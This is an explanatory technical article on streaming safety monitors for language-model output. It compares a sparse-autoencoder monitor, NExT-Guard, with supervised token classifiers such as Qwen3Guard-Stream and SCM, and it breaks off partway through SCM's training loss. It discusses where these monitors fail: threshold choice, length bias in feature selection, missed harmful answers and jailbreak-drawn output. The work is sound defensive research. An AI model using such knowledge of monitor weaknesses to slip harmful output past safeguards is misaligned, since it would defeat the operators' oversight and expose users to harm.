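# Training-free sparse-autoencoder monitors and supervised streaming classifiers for harmful language-model output

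## Guards that read a finished answer and guards that read it as it is written

Companies that offer a language model to the public usually run a second program beside it to catch harmful text, such as instructions for building a weapon or encouragement of self-harm. Researchers call this program a guard, a guardrail or a safeguard. A post-hoc guard judges a prompt or an answer once it is complete. A streaming guard judges an answer after each token or sentence while the model is still writing, so the operator can stop it partway. Most streaming guards are classifiers trained for the job. Some researchers now propose to skip that training and instead monitor a few of a language model's internal signals, extracted with a network called a sparse autoencoder.

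### Delay or exposure

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes the prompt and everything written so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and appends it. The probability of a whole text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ is therefore a product of single steps,

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

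where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. Long answers take time to produce. By default, according to OpenAI's *Streaming API responses*, the company's interface holds the output back until it is complete and sends it in one piece. With streaming switched on, an application can show the beginning of an answer while the model is still working on the rest.

Post-hoc guards suit the default arrangement, in which the user receives the answer only once it is complete. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the two bad options these guards leave an operator who streams. The operator can show tokens as they are generated and check the answer at the end, but the user will already have read any harmful text before it is withdrawn. Or the operator can hold back the whole answer until the check is finished, but then the user waits as long as they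 would without streaming. OpenAI warns developers that partial answers are harder to moderate, and its own moderation scores arrive only after the full output is complete.

Commercial products compromise between the two approaches by scanning output in chunks. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a synchronous mode, which buffers and scans each chunk before releasing it, and an asynchronous mode, which sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background, so inappropriate text may reach the user before the scan catches up. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, in a version from 2024, describes the same choice and specifies that in asynchronous mode the filter's signal arrives within about 1,000 characters (well over a hundred English words) of the offending passage.

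One remedy is to run a post-hoc guard repeatedly on the growing text. Li, Sheng and colleagues point to products that do this and see two drawbacks. The guard has to reprocess the same text, and it stops harmful answers late because it was trained on complete texts and works better the more of the answer it has. Developers have therefore begun to build guards for unfinished text. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen language model team, presents one guard of each kind. Qwen3Guard-Gen judges a whole text, and Qwen3Guard-Stream has an extra classification layer that labels every token as it arrives.

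*SentGuard* (2026) argues that single tokens carry too little meaning and make a guard's decisions unstable, so it checks each completed sentence instead and releases only those that pass. Checking whole sentences gives the guard more context but makes it somewhat slower.

Every streaming guard, however, must judge an answer without seeing the rest of it. In the formal definition in *FreoStream* (2026), the guard at step $t$ sees the user's query, the earlier tokens of the answer and the token $y_t$. It must then return "safe" or "unsafe", which determines whether the answer continues or is blocked. The paper says that not seeing the rest leads guards to block sensitive but harmless answers and to miss harmful ones drawn out by a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training). For example, an answer that begins "To kill the" may continue with "frozen process, open a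 terminal", but at the word "kill" the guard can judge only from the prompt and the text so far.

### Three places to read from

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) introduces StreamGuard, which reads the text of a partial answer and predicts how harmful its likely continuations are. A guard that needs only the text works with any language model, including one the operator can reach only through another company's interface.

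A monitor can also read the hidden states of a separate guard model, which are the vectors the guard computes internally for each token. The guard is itself a language model, and it reads the answer as the other model writes it. The Streaming Content Monitor (SCM) of Li, Sheng and colleagues works this way, as does NExT-Guard, the sparse-autoencoder monitor at the centre of the comparison. The main version of NExT-Guard (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the hidden states of Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a post-hoc guard. The operator needs only the writing model's text, but must run a second large model over every token.

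Finally, a monitor can read the hidden states of the model that is writing. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, attach a small network to a frozen language model and score each token from the vectors the model already computes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar monitor, a logistic regression or small neural network on the hidden states of one middle layer. This avoids running a second large model, but it requires access to the writing model's internals, and a new writing model will usually need a newly fitted monitor.

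### Hidden states and the direction of reading

A language model has a stack of layers, and each layer produces one vector per token, called a hidden state. The hidden state reflects both the token and the information from the preceding text that later layers use to predict what comes next, so the word "shoot" gets a different vector in a text about photography than in a text about a murder.

Models that generate text are causal. Attention, the operation through which one position draws on others, reaches only backwards in them. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, state the consequence: the hidden state at position $t$ depends on the tokens up to $t$ and on nothing after them,

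$$h_t = F(x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

The vector for the fortieth token is therefore the same however long the answer runs, so a monitor can read it immediately and doesn't have to revise it later. In encoder models such as BERT, which many older moderation tools use, every position draws on the text to both sides, so each new token changes all the vectors and the guard has to process the whole text again.

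Causality also lets developers fit a streaming monitor on finished texts. A language model processes a given text in one pass during prefill, then writes new text token by token during decode, reusing stored results for earlier tokens. Mallagundla and Patel rely on the fact that the model computes each token's hidden state in the same way in both cases. A developer can therefore pass thousands of labelled, finished answers through the model, fit a monitor to the resulting hidden states and run it unchanged on live output.

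The guarantee covers only the computation, so the finished texts may still differ from what a model writes once deployed. Li, Wu and colleagues complain that the usual safety datasets contain answers from older models or toxic text written by people, and that the wording of either may differ from the protected model's.

### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in a hidden state seldom mean anything on their own. According to the superposition hypothesis, a language model stores more concepts than its vectors have entries by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network meant to separate these concepts. It converts a hidden state into a much longer vector with only a few active entries, from which it can approximately reconstruct the original.

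In the notation of Fang and colleagues, an encoder turns the hidden state $h$, with $d$ entries, into a vector $z$ with $M$ entries, where $M$ is much larger than $d$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an estimate $\hat{h}$:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The SAE learns the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$. Each entry $z_j$ is an SAE feature, and column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that this feature contributes to the rebuilt vector. The function $\sigma$ makes $z$ sparse. In a TopK SAE, the type that Fang and colleagues describe, $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The SAEs that Mallagundla and Patel use, made for Google's Gemma 3 models, have 16,384 features per layer and instead set to zero every entry below a threshold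 learned for that feature.

Training a TopK SAE adjusts the matrices and the offset to reduce the average squared distance $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$. This stage uses no safety labels.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let the hidden state have two entries, $h = (2, 2)$, let the offset be $(1, 0)$, and let there be four features with the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, which serve as the rows of the encoder and the columns of the decoder. Subtracting the offset gives $(1, 2)$. Multiplying by the encoder gives $1$, $2$, $-1$ and $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.2$. With $k = 1$, only the largest survives:

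$$z = (0, 0, 0, 2.2).$$

The decoder then returns $\hat{h} = (1, 0) + 2.2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.32, 1.76)$, at a squared distance of $0.16$ from the original.

If the fourth feature responded to text about explosives, a monitor could follow that one number from token to token and ignore the other three. Features often do respond to one recognisable concept, although the training objective doesn't require it. The missing $0.16$ matters in practice because a monitor that reads only the features loses whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, while a dense probe, a small classifier that reads $h$ directly, does not.

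### Precision, recall, F1 and the threshold

Whatever it reads, a monitor produces a score, and the threshold is the score above which it raises an alarm. Suppose that an operator tests a guard on 200 answers, 40 of them unsafe:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Safe answers | 20 | 140 | 160 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here $30/50 = 0.60$. Recall is the share of unsafe answers that set off an alarm, $30/40 = 0.75$. The false-positive rate is the share of safe answers that set one off, $20/160 = 0.125$. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean,

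$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67,$$

which papers on guards usually print as 66.7. It lies closer to the lower of the two values, so a guard cannot earn a high F1 by doing well on one and badly on the other.

All four figures depend on the threshold, so an F1 score describes a guard at one threshold only. If, at a lower threshold, the guard caught 36 of the unsafe answers but also stopped 60 safe ones, recall would rise to 0.90, precision would fall to 0.375 and F1 would fall to 0.53.

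The 140 safe answers that passed without an alarm are not counted in F1, so the score depends on the mix of safe and harmful answers in the test set. With 1,600 safe answers instead of 160 and the same false-positive rate, the guard would raise 200 false alarms. Recall would not change, but precision would drop to 0.13 and F1 to 0.22. An operator whose users mostly ask harmless questions learns more from the false-positive rate than from F1.

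A streaming guard applies its threshold to every token, so it needs a rule for when to stop the answer, such as after one alarm or after several in a row. If one alarm is enough, a harmless answer of 500 tokens gives the guard 500 chances to be wrong. With a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand tokens and independent errors, the guard would stop 39 per cent of such answers. Real errors cluster, so the true share would be lower, but a token classifier still has to be far more accurate per token than its operator wants it to be per answer. Li, Sheng and colleagues let the operator balance missed alarms against false ones by setting how many harmful tokens must accumulate before the answer stops.

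### Two kinds of label

Developers need labelled text to fit or test any of these monitors. A response-level label marks a whole text as safe or unsafe, while token-level labels mark each token. The two can differ greatly within the same answer. In the dataset that Li, Sheng and colleagues assembled, only about a third of the words in harmful answers are labelled harmful, by the paper's own partly automatic method. The rest are introductions, connecting words and harmless advice. By that count, a developer who copied the response-level label onto every token would mislabel most of the tokens in a harmful answer.

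Fang and colleagues object to token-level labels because annotators must go through every token, whether a token is harmful often depends on text far away from it, and a change in safety policy means labelling and training again. They present token-level supervision as the main way to build a streaming guard and list Kelp as an example. However, Li, Wu and colleagues write that they had only response-level labels for Kelp and designed its training to work without token-level ones. So a developer can train a streaming classifier without token-level labels.

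Fang and colleagues call NExT-Guard training-free because it fits no classifier by gradient descent, though it still uses response-level labels to choose and weight its SAE features. They claim that token-level training is unnecessary because a well-trained post-hoc guard already carries a usable risk signal at every token. Such a guard is causal, so it computes a hidden state at each token, but the states halfway through an answer may hold little evidence of harm, since the guard has to classify the answer only at the end. The main evidence Fang and colleagues offer for their claim is a benchmark comparison of F1 scores between NExT-Guard, post-hoc guards and trained streaming guards.

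## How a sparse-autoencoder monitor scores each token

An operator calibrates NExT-Guard once, using texts with response-level labels to pick a few dozen SAE features and give each one a weight. On live text, the monitor multiplies each selected feature's activation by its weight at every token, adds up the products and stops the answer if the sum exceeds a threshold.

### From labelled texts to weighted features

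Fang and colleagues build their calibration set from the training splits of existing safety datasets, which have one label, safe or unsafe, for each text. They run every text through the backbone, the language model whose hidden states the monitor reads, and encode each token's hidden state with the SAE. In the Qwen team's SAEs for Qwen3-8B (*Qwen-Scope*, 2026), for example, only 50 or 100 of about 65,000 features are active at any one token.

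Chat models normally receive control tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Fang and colleagues leave these out and use a plain-text template that puts "User:" before the query and the answer after it. They explain that SAEs usually learn from random chunks of ordinary text, and that control tokens often have hidden states of abnormally large magnitude, which disturb the features. They also mask the template so that only the query and answer tokens count.

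*Qwen-Scope* reports that Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B often produce hidden states of extreme magnitude at the first token of an input, and the Qwen team excluded such states when it trained its SAEs. The mask avoids this problem by removing the word "User", which contains the first token in NExT-Guard's template.

This format suits the SAE better than it suits the guard. According to Hugging Face's *Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B* page, the guard handles safety classification as an instruction-following task. It normally receives a request to classify a conversation and then generates a verdict. NExT-Guard gives it only the conversation, with no request for a verdict.

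The labels belong to whole texts and the activations to single tokens, so Fang and colleagues need one number per feature for each text. They take the feature's highest activation anywhere in the text $Y$:

$$v_j(Y) = \max_t z_{t,j}.$$

If a feature activates at 0, 0, 2.3 and 0.4 on the four tokens of a short text, its value for that text is the maximum, 2.3. The average would be 0.68, and each additional harmless token would lower it. The maximum therefore suits harmful answers in which only a few words are dangerous.

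Fang and colleagues then compare the values for unsafe texts with those for safe ones. With $\mu$ for the mean and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation, the score of feature $j$ is

$$s_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_j^{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_j^{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_j^{\text{safe}}}.$$

Two invented features show how it works:

| Feature | Unsafe mean (sd) | Safe mean (sd) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
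| A | 2.0 (1.0) | 0.2 (0.4) | 1.8 / 1.4 = 1.29 |
| B | 0.9 (1.2) | 0.3 (0.8) | 0.6 / 2.0 = 0.30 |

Feature A is usually strong in unsafe texts and nearly inactive in safe ones. Feature B is also stronger on average in unsafe texts, but its values vary so much within each group that the operator can infer little from them about any single text.

Fang and colleagues divide by the standard deviations because SAE features sometimes produce isolated extreme values. A plain difference of means could favour a feature that spikes in one unsafe text and stays silent in all the others. The division also counts against specialised features, however. Take a feature that activates at the same strength $a$ in a share $p$ of the unsafe texts and never activates in a safe one. Its unsafe mean is $pa$, its unsafe standard deviation is $a\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and its safe mean and standard deviation are both zero,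 so

$$s = \frac{pa}{a\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

The strength cancels out of the score. If recipes for poison make up 5 per cent of the unsafe texts, a feature that detects all of them with no false alarms scores 0.23, less than feature B. The harms NExT-Guard catches therefore depend partly on how common each one is in the calibration set.

Fang and colleagues offer some evidence that the score still finds useful specialized features. They tested single features as detectors of violence, sexual content, privacy violations and criminal planning in the Aegis2.0 dataset. Features with higher scores tended to have higher precision and recall. However, all four harms are broad categories, and the problem is worst for rare harms.

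They also ranked the features by three other measures: the F1 of a classifier that uses only that feature, the feature's correlation with the label, and its mutual information with the label, which is how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. They report that all the measures gave highly consistent rankings.

A developer with token-level labels would not need to take each feature's maximum activation over a text. Mallagundla and Patel, whose monitor tracks topics rather than harm, had a topic label for each of 8.2 million answer tokens in synthetic conversations. One of their selection rules keeps the features whose mean activation differs most between topics relative to the spread within a topic. This rule resembles NExT-Guard's score, but it compares activations on individual tokens, whereas NExT-Guard compares peak activations over whole texts.

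### From weighted features to a stop

Fang and colleagues keep the features with the highest scores, about 32 of them, and use the scores as weights. At token $t$ of a live text, the risk score is the weighted sum over the set $\mathcal{F}$ of these features,

$$S_t = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{F}} s_j\, z_{t,j},$$

and the monitor raises an alarm at the first token where $S_t$ exceeds the threshold.

Suppose the monitor uses only features A and B. A token that activates them at 1.5 and 0.5 scores $1.29 \times 1.5 + 0.30 \times 0.5 \approx 2.08$. In the following answer it is the third token:

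| Token | Feature A | Feature B | Risk score | Threshold 1.5 | Threshold 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.27 | continue | continue |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.51 | continue | continue |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.08 | stop | continue |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0 | 2.70 | – | stop |

With the lower threshold, the monitor stops the answer one token earlier but also stops more harmless answers. If feature A peaks at 1.2 in a harmless text, which is 2.5 standard deviations above its safe mean, the score reaches 1.54 and triggers an alarm at a threshold of 1.5 but not at 2.5. Both thresholds would miss a harmful answer in which feature A peaks at 1.0 and feature B does not activate, because the score never rises above 1.29. Such answers would not be unusual, since a peak of 1.0 is only one standard deviation below feature A's unsafe mean.

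The calibration formula does not determine the threshold, and Fang and colleagues do not report how they set it. Their appendices describe the feature selection and test conditions but give no threshold value or procedure for choosing one. An operator could choose the threshold using labelled texts held back from calibration. If the researchers chose it using the benchmarks themselves, the reported F1 scores would be too high.

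Every weight in the sum is positive, because the ranking keeps only the features that respond most to unsafe text, so no feature can lower the risk score. When an answer begins "To kill the frozen process", a feature for computing cannot offset a feature for violence, and the score stays low only if the violence feature barely activates. A logistic regression trained on the same features could give the computing feature a negative weight.

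Features with large activations also dominate the sum. If feature A's activations were twice as large, the numerator and denominator of its score would both double, so its weight would stay at 1.29 but its contribution at each token would double. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier that also uses means and variances, avoids this. For uncorrelated features, it divides the difference in means by the variance, so doubling a feature's activations halves its weight and leaves its contribution unchanged. The sum also counts the same evidence twice if two of the 32 features respond to the same concept.

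Finally, the risk score uses no stored state of its own. Earlier tokens affect a token's score only through the information the backbone has carried into the current hidden state. Mallagundla and Patel also include detectors that use information from earlier steps, such as a recurrent network that updates a stored state at each token, and train them by gradient descent on token-level labels.

### A variant that makes its own token labels

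Fang and colleagues also describe a variant, NExT-Guard*, which does fit a classifier to individual tokens, using token-level labels that it derives from the response-level ones.

Fang and colleagues first treat every SAE feature at layer 18 as a crude classifier that labels an answer unsafe if the feature activates anywhere in it. They compute each classifier's F1 against the response-level labels. They then use the three best features to label tokens and keep the best 10,000 as inputs for the final classifier.

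A token then receives the pseudo-label "unsafe" if the whole answer is labelled unsafe and at least one of the three labelling features is active at that token. All other tokens are labelled safe. Suppose one labelling feature responds to explosives. In an answer that explains how to build a bomb, it activates at "powder" and "fuse", so these two words are labelled unsafe and the polite introduction is labelled safe. In a history lesson about mining, it may activate at the same words, but they are labelled safe because the whole lesson is labelled safe.

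The last step trains a random forest to predict the pseudo-labels from the 10,000 features. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which splits the data by whether particular features exceed certain values. The labelling features also activate in safe texts, so the forest can't just copy them and has to use the other features to distinguish activations in harmful answers from the rest. It then returns a probability of harm for each token of live text.

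The pseudo-labels can be no better than the three features behind them. If all three respond to weapons and violence, an answer that encourages an eating disorder may activate none of them. Every token in that answer is then labeled safe, and the forest learns to treat such language as safe.

Fang and colleagues report that NExT-Guard* performs about as well as the main method. They suspect that the forest loses information by judging each token in isolation, and they propose adding features from the tokens before and after. A streaming guard can use the earlier tokens immediately, but it has to wait for the model to write the later ones.

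### Which sparse autoencoder?

In the abstract, Fang and colleagues attribute the method's low cost to "pretrained SAEs from publicly available base LLMs", where a base model is a language model before any instruction or safety training. The version on the ICML site has the same wording. In the experimental section, however, they refer to training an SAE on Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, the guard they use as the main backbone. They do not name a published SAE that would resolve this discrepancy.

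The formulas also leave this unclear. The paper describes a TopK SAE for the main method, but the formula for NExT-Guard* uses a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and keeps every positive one.

If Fang and colleagues took a finished SAE for a base model and applied it to the guard, the method needs as little compute as the abstract says. In a model card for its own SAEs, copied on GitCode, the Qwen team calls it "also reasonable" in most situations to use a base model's SAE on later versions of that model. But safety training may have changed the guard's hidden states in ways the SAE never learned to reconstruct, so the monitor could miss some of what distinguishes the guard from the base model.

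An SAE trained on the guard's own hidden states should fit them better, but training one is a substantial job. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) gives the settings for an SAE at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B-Base. It has 65,536 features for hidden states of 4,096 entries, so its two matrices alone hold about 537 million weights. The training run covered 500 million tokens in 244,140 steps of Adam, a common form of gradient descent.

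Neuronpedia (2026), an online catalogue of SAE features, lists a suitable public SAE by Adam Karvonen for layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with a release date of April 2026. Fang and colleagues submitted their paper in February, so they could have used this SAE only if Karvonen had made it available before the listed date. The Qwen team released its own SAEs for the model in May. Anyone trying to reproduce the published results has to guess which SAE Fang and colleagues used.

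### What "training-free" covers

Most of NExT-Guard's parts come from training of some kind:

| Part | Method of fitting | Safety labels |
|---|---|---|
| Guard used as backbone | gradient descent | on whole prompts and answers |
| Sparse autoencoder | gradient descent | none |
| Choice and weights of features | means and standard deviations | on whole texts |
| Random forest (NExT-Guard* only) | decision trees | pseudo-labels for tokens |
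| Threshold | not reported | not reported |

NExT-Guard is "training-free" only in how it chooses and weights features. The guard in the first row was trained on many human and machine judgements about safety, and NExT-Guard depends on that training because it reads the guard's hidden states. According to the Hugging Face page, the training data for the Qwen3Guard series contains 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses. Fang and colleagues acknowledge the dependence when they say that a well-trained post-hoc guard already contains the signal. They also test plain Qwen3-8B, which has had no such training, as a backbone.

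The monitor is not unsupervised either, because it uses labels to pick its features. If someone swapped every safe and unsafe label in the calibration set, each feature's score would change sign, and NExT-Guard would pick features typical of safe answers and stop those answers. Fang and colleagues use the phrase "our supervised approach" for NExT-Guard*.

Other researchers also use "training-free" loosely. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) describes a training-free guardrail that compares a new prompt's hidden activations with those of 50 safe and unsafe prompts. It runs no gradient descent, but it needs the labels on those prompts to classify anything. *Qwen-Scope* describes a similar monitor more precisely, as using "no gradient-based fitting after the SAE is fixed".

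That monitor resembles NExT-Guard but is simpler. The Qwen team ran 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts in each of 13 languages through Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. For each feature, they computed the share of toxic texts in which it activates at least once, minus the same share for clean texts. They kept up to ten features with the largest differences and called a new text toxic if any of these had an activation above zero anywhere in it, without weighting the features. On English texts, the best layer of each model reached an F1 above 0.90. When the team used only a tenth of the toxic examples to choose features, the classifiers kept about 99 per cent of their performance.

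The monitor still needs some labelled data because the SAE has so many features that some will score well by chance. Suppose a feature's values have the same bell-shaped distribution in safe and unsafe texts. Its true score under NExT-Guard's formula is zero, but with $n$ texts in each group, its measured score will vary with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{2n}$. Among 65,000 such features, the highest score will be a little more than four standard deviations above zero. That is about 0.4 with 50 texts in each group, which is higher than feature B's score, and about 0.07 with 2,000. A calibration set of a few thousand texts is therefore enough to exclude most accidental features, and it is very small compared with the data used to build the guard.

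The origin of the labels matters as well as their number. Fang and colleagues test NExT-Guard on Aegis2.0, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails and other benchmarks, and describe their calibration data as training splits of existing safety datasets. If that data includes the training splits of the same benchmarks, NExT-Guard selects its features using the same labelling rules that are used to score it, an advantage that a guard trained on other datasets would not have.

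### Long answers and short refusals

Taking the maximum over tokens may bias scores toward long texts, a possibility Fang and colleagues do not test. A feature has more chances to activate in a longer text, so its maximum tends to be higher whether or not the text is harmful. In a dataset of answers, the unsafe texts may be detailed replies to harmful requests, while many of the safe ones may be refusals of a sentence or two. A feature could then get a high score partly because it activates more strongly in long answers than in short ones.

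A real feature shows how large the effect could be. Neuronpedia describes one feature of Karvonen's layer-18 SAE as responding to URLs and file paths, and records it as active on 0.653 per cent of tokens in a sample of general text. If its activations were independent from token to token, the chance that it activates at least once in a text of $n$ tokens would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.00653)^n,$$

which is 18 per cent for a refusal of 30 tokens and 86 per cent for an answer of 300. Now suppose that all the unsafe texts in a calibration set have 300 tokens, that all the safe ones have 30, and that the feature always activates at the same strength. NExT-Guard's formula would give it a score of 0.93, three times that of feature B, although URLs and file paths have nothing to do with harm.

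The bias would be smaller in real data than in this example, because activations cluster (a text with one file path often contains several) and both groups mix long and short texts. If the safe answers were longer than the unsafe ones, the bias would reverse and lower the scores of useful features.

All four ranking measures use the same maxima and labels, so their agreement does not rule out the bias. In the example above, with equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts, a classifier using only the URL feature would reach an F1 of 0.84. NExT-Guard* ranks features in this way, by whether they activate anywhere in the answer. The Qwen team's rule can have the same bias and would give the URL feature a difference of 0.68.

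Length is unlikely to explain everything NExT-Guard detects. Fang and colleagues show token-by-token activations for several selected features, which rise sharply on dangerous passages and stay comparatively low elsewhere. A feature selected only because of length would not behave like that. But the researchers chose these features as representative examples, so they don't establish that the rest of the 32 behave the same way.

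The bias would do the most harm in deployment. A feature chosen because it marks long answers will also activate in long harmless ones, such as a tutorial or a travel plan, and each activation adds to the risk score. Benchmarks in which most safe answers are short would reveal few of these false alarms.

Several easy checks would show whether this happens. Researchers could measure how well token count alone separates safe from unsafe calibration texts. They could reselect the features, either using safe and unsafe texts of equal length or taking each maximum over the same number of tokens, and count how many of the original 32 remain. They could also run the finished monitor on long, harmless answers and record how often each feature activates.

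## How supervised streaming classifiers learn to judge each token

NExT-Guard gets its weights from a formula applied to whole texts. A supervised streaming classifier learns its weights by gradient descent, which adjusts them step by step until the classifier's output at each token is close to a target. The developer has to supply a target for each token, but most safety datasets label only whole texts. Qwen3Guard-Stream, SCM and Kelp use different methods to produce the missing labels, and the method strongly affects when each monitor stops an answer.

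### Qwen3Guard-Stream: labels from simulated continuations

Qwen3Guard-Stream starts from a pretrained Qwen3 language model with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. The Qwen team attached two small classifiers, called heads, to the model's last layer. One head judges the user's prompt and the other judges the answer. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives both heads the same structure. With $h_t$ for the hidden state at token $t$ of the answer,

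$$x_t = \text{LayerNorm}(W_{\text{pre}} h_t), \qquad p_t = \text{softmax}(W_{\text{risk}}\, x_t), \qquad q_t = \text{softmax}(W_{\text{cat}}\, x_t).$$

LayerNorm rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread, and softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The output $p_t$ contains the probabilities of "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", and $q_t$ contains one for each category of harm, such as violence or self-harm. The prompt head makes one prediction, at the marker that ends the user's message, while the answer head makes a prediction at every token.

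Unlike NExT-Guard's weights, the learned matrices can hold negative numbers, so signs of a harmless context can lower the risk.

To train the answer head, the Qwen team had to find the token at which each harmful answer turns harmful. It used language models for this, in two steps. It first cut the answer after token $i$ and had several language models continue from there. Qwen3Guard-Gen then judged each completed answer. Token $i$ passes this test if at least 85 per cent of the completed answers come out as unsafe or controversial:

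$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{Gen}(P_i \oplus R_{i,j}) \in \{\text{unsafe}, \text{controversial}\}\big] \ge 0.85.$$

Here $P_i$ is the answer up to token $i$, $R_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th continuation, $\oplus$ joins the two, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The team chose 85 per cent because it matched human safety annotations well in pilot experiments.

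In the second step, a larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, reads only $P_i$ and decides whether the text is unsafe as it stands. The team added this step because some language models produce harmful text even after a harmless opening, so continuations can overstate the risk.

An invented example shows how the steps combine. A user has asked how to break into a colleague's email account:

| Latest part of the answer | Harmful continuations | Judge model | Label |
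|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure," | 70% | safe | safe |
| "here are the steps." | 95% | safe | safe |
| "Send her a fake login page" | 100% | unsafe | unsafe |
| "and remember that this is illegal." | – | – | unsafe |

The first token that passes both tests is the boundary. The team gives this token and every later one the label of the whole answer, and labels all earlier tokens safe. The labels change only once in an answer. Even the closing warning in the example counts as unsafe, because the label describes the answer so far, not the latest words.

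This procedure replaces annotators' hours with computing time. With ten continuations per position, a 300-token answer requires 3,000 continuations, each classified by Qwen3Guard-Gen, plus the judge model's verdicts.

Models also produced many of the whole-answer labels from which the procedure starts. The Qwen team mixed human-annotated and synthetic data and labelled the unlabelled part by a vote among several Qwen models, using a small hand-labelled set as a reference. The vote reached an F1 above 0.9 on a human-labelled validation set. To find controversial texts, the team trained pairs of models on one half of the data, one with extra safe examples and the other with extra unsafe examples. It then used each pair to label the other half and marked texts as "controversial" where the two models disagreed.

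Training then minimises the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the head gives to the correct label. A head that gives the correct level a probability of 0.8 incurs a loss of 0.22, and one that gives it 0.1 incurs a loss of 2.30. The loss for an answer of $T$ tokens is the average

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(-\log p_t[\text{level}_t] - \log q_t[\text{category}_t]\big),$$

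where the second term applies only to tokens whose label is not "safe". Every token counts equally, so the loss gives no special reward for a prompt alarm. If the head recognises the harm ten tokens late in an answer of 300, it gets only ten of the 300 terms wrong.

Qwen3Guard-Stream raises an alarm when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial, which protects against isolated errors. If errors were independent and affected one token in a thousand, this rule would stop about 0.05 per cent of harmless 500-token answers, compared with 39 per cent for a rule that needs only one flagged token. Real errors cluster, so the benefit is smaller in practice. With an accurate head, the rule delays the alarm by only one token, because every token after the boundary has the label "unsafe" and the head keeps flagging tokens once it has started.

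On seven sets of English answers, the 8B version reached an average F1 of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for Qwen3Guard-Gen of the same size. For each guard and set, the average uses whichever treatment of "controversial" gave the higher score. The Qwen team attributes the gap to the missing context and the simpler classification head.

### SCM: labels from sentences and parts of speech

Li, Sheng and colleagues trained the Streaming Content Monitor on FineHarm, a dataset they built from about 29,000 prompt-answer pairs. They took answers from WildGuard, an existing safety dataset, and generated more with an "uncensored" version of Llama 3.1 that rarely refuses. They labelled each new answer as harmful or not by a vote among three automatic moderation tools: Google's Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's LlamaGuard.

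The researchers then tried three ways of finding the harmful words. The first compared how likely an uncensored model and its safety-trained counterpart were to write each token, and marked the tokens with a large difference. The second asked GPT-4o-mini to make the answer harmless by deleting words, and marked what it deleted. The researchers inspected the results by hand and found neither method reliable. In the third method, which they adopted, a language model labeled each sentence as harmful or harmless. A part-of-speech tagger then found the content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, in the harmful sentences. The researchers labeled these words harmful and all others benign.

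A small SCM trained on each set of labels reached a macro F1 of 89.9 with the first method, 92.8 with the second and 97.9 with the third. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign answers.

The part-of-speech rule is crude. In "Take the blue pen and forge her signature", it marks "blue" and "pen" as harmful along with "forge". It also marks "Take", although nothing harmful has appeared yet. A monitor that reads from left to right must score "Take" before the rest of the sentence arrives, so such labels partly train it to predict whether harmful text will follow.

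A filtering step probably made the dataset easier than real traffic. Li, Sheng and colleagues kept an answer labelled harmful only if at least one of its sentences was also labelled harmful, and an answer labelled benign only if none were. They started with 14,064 harmful and 29,564 benign answers and finished with 12,837 and 16,245. The filter is the only removal step they describe, so it presumably removed 9 per cent of the harmful answers and 45 per cent of the benign ones.

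Li, Sheng and colleagues instructed the labelling model to flag sentences that were harmful or merely sensitive. The benign answers they discarded therefore probably include many harmless discussions of sensitive subjects, which are the texts a guard is most likely to flag by mistake. They split the data into training, validation and test sets after discarding these answers, so the test set lacks them too.

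SCM itself is a Qwen2.5 language model of 0.5, 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, all of which the researchers fine-tuned. A token scorer gives each token a probability of harm, $c_t$. During training only, a second scorer reads the hidden state of the last token and gives a probability $c_{\text{hol}}$ that the whole answer is harmful. The loss combines three terms:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{tok}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{hol}} + \beta L_{\text{logic}}.$$

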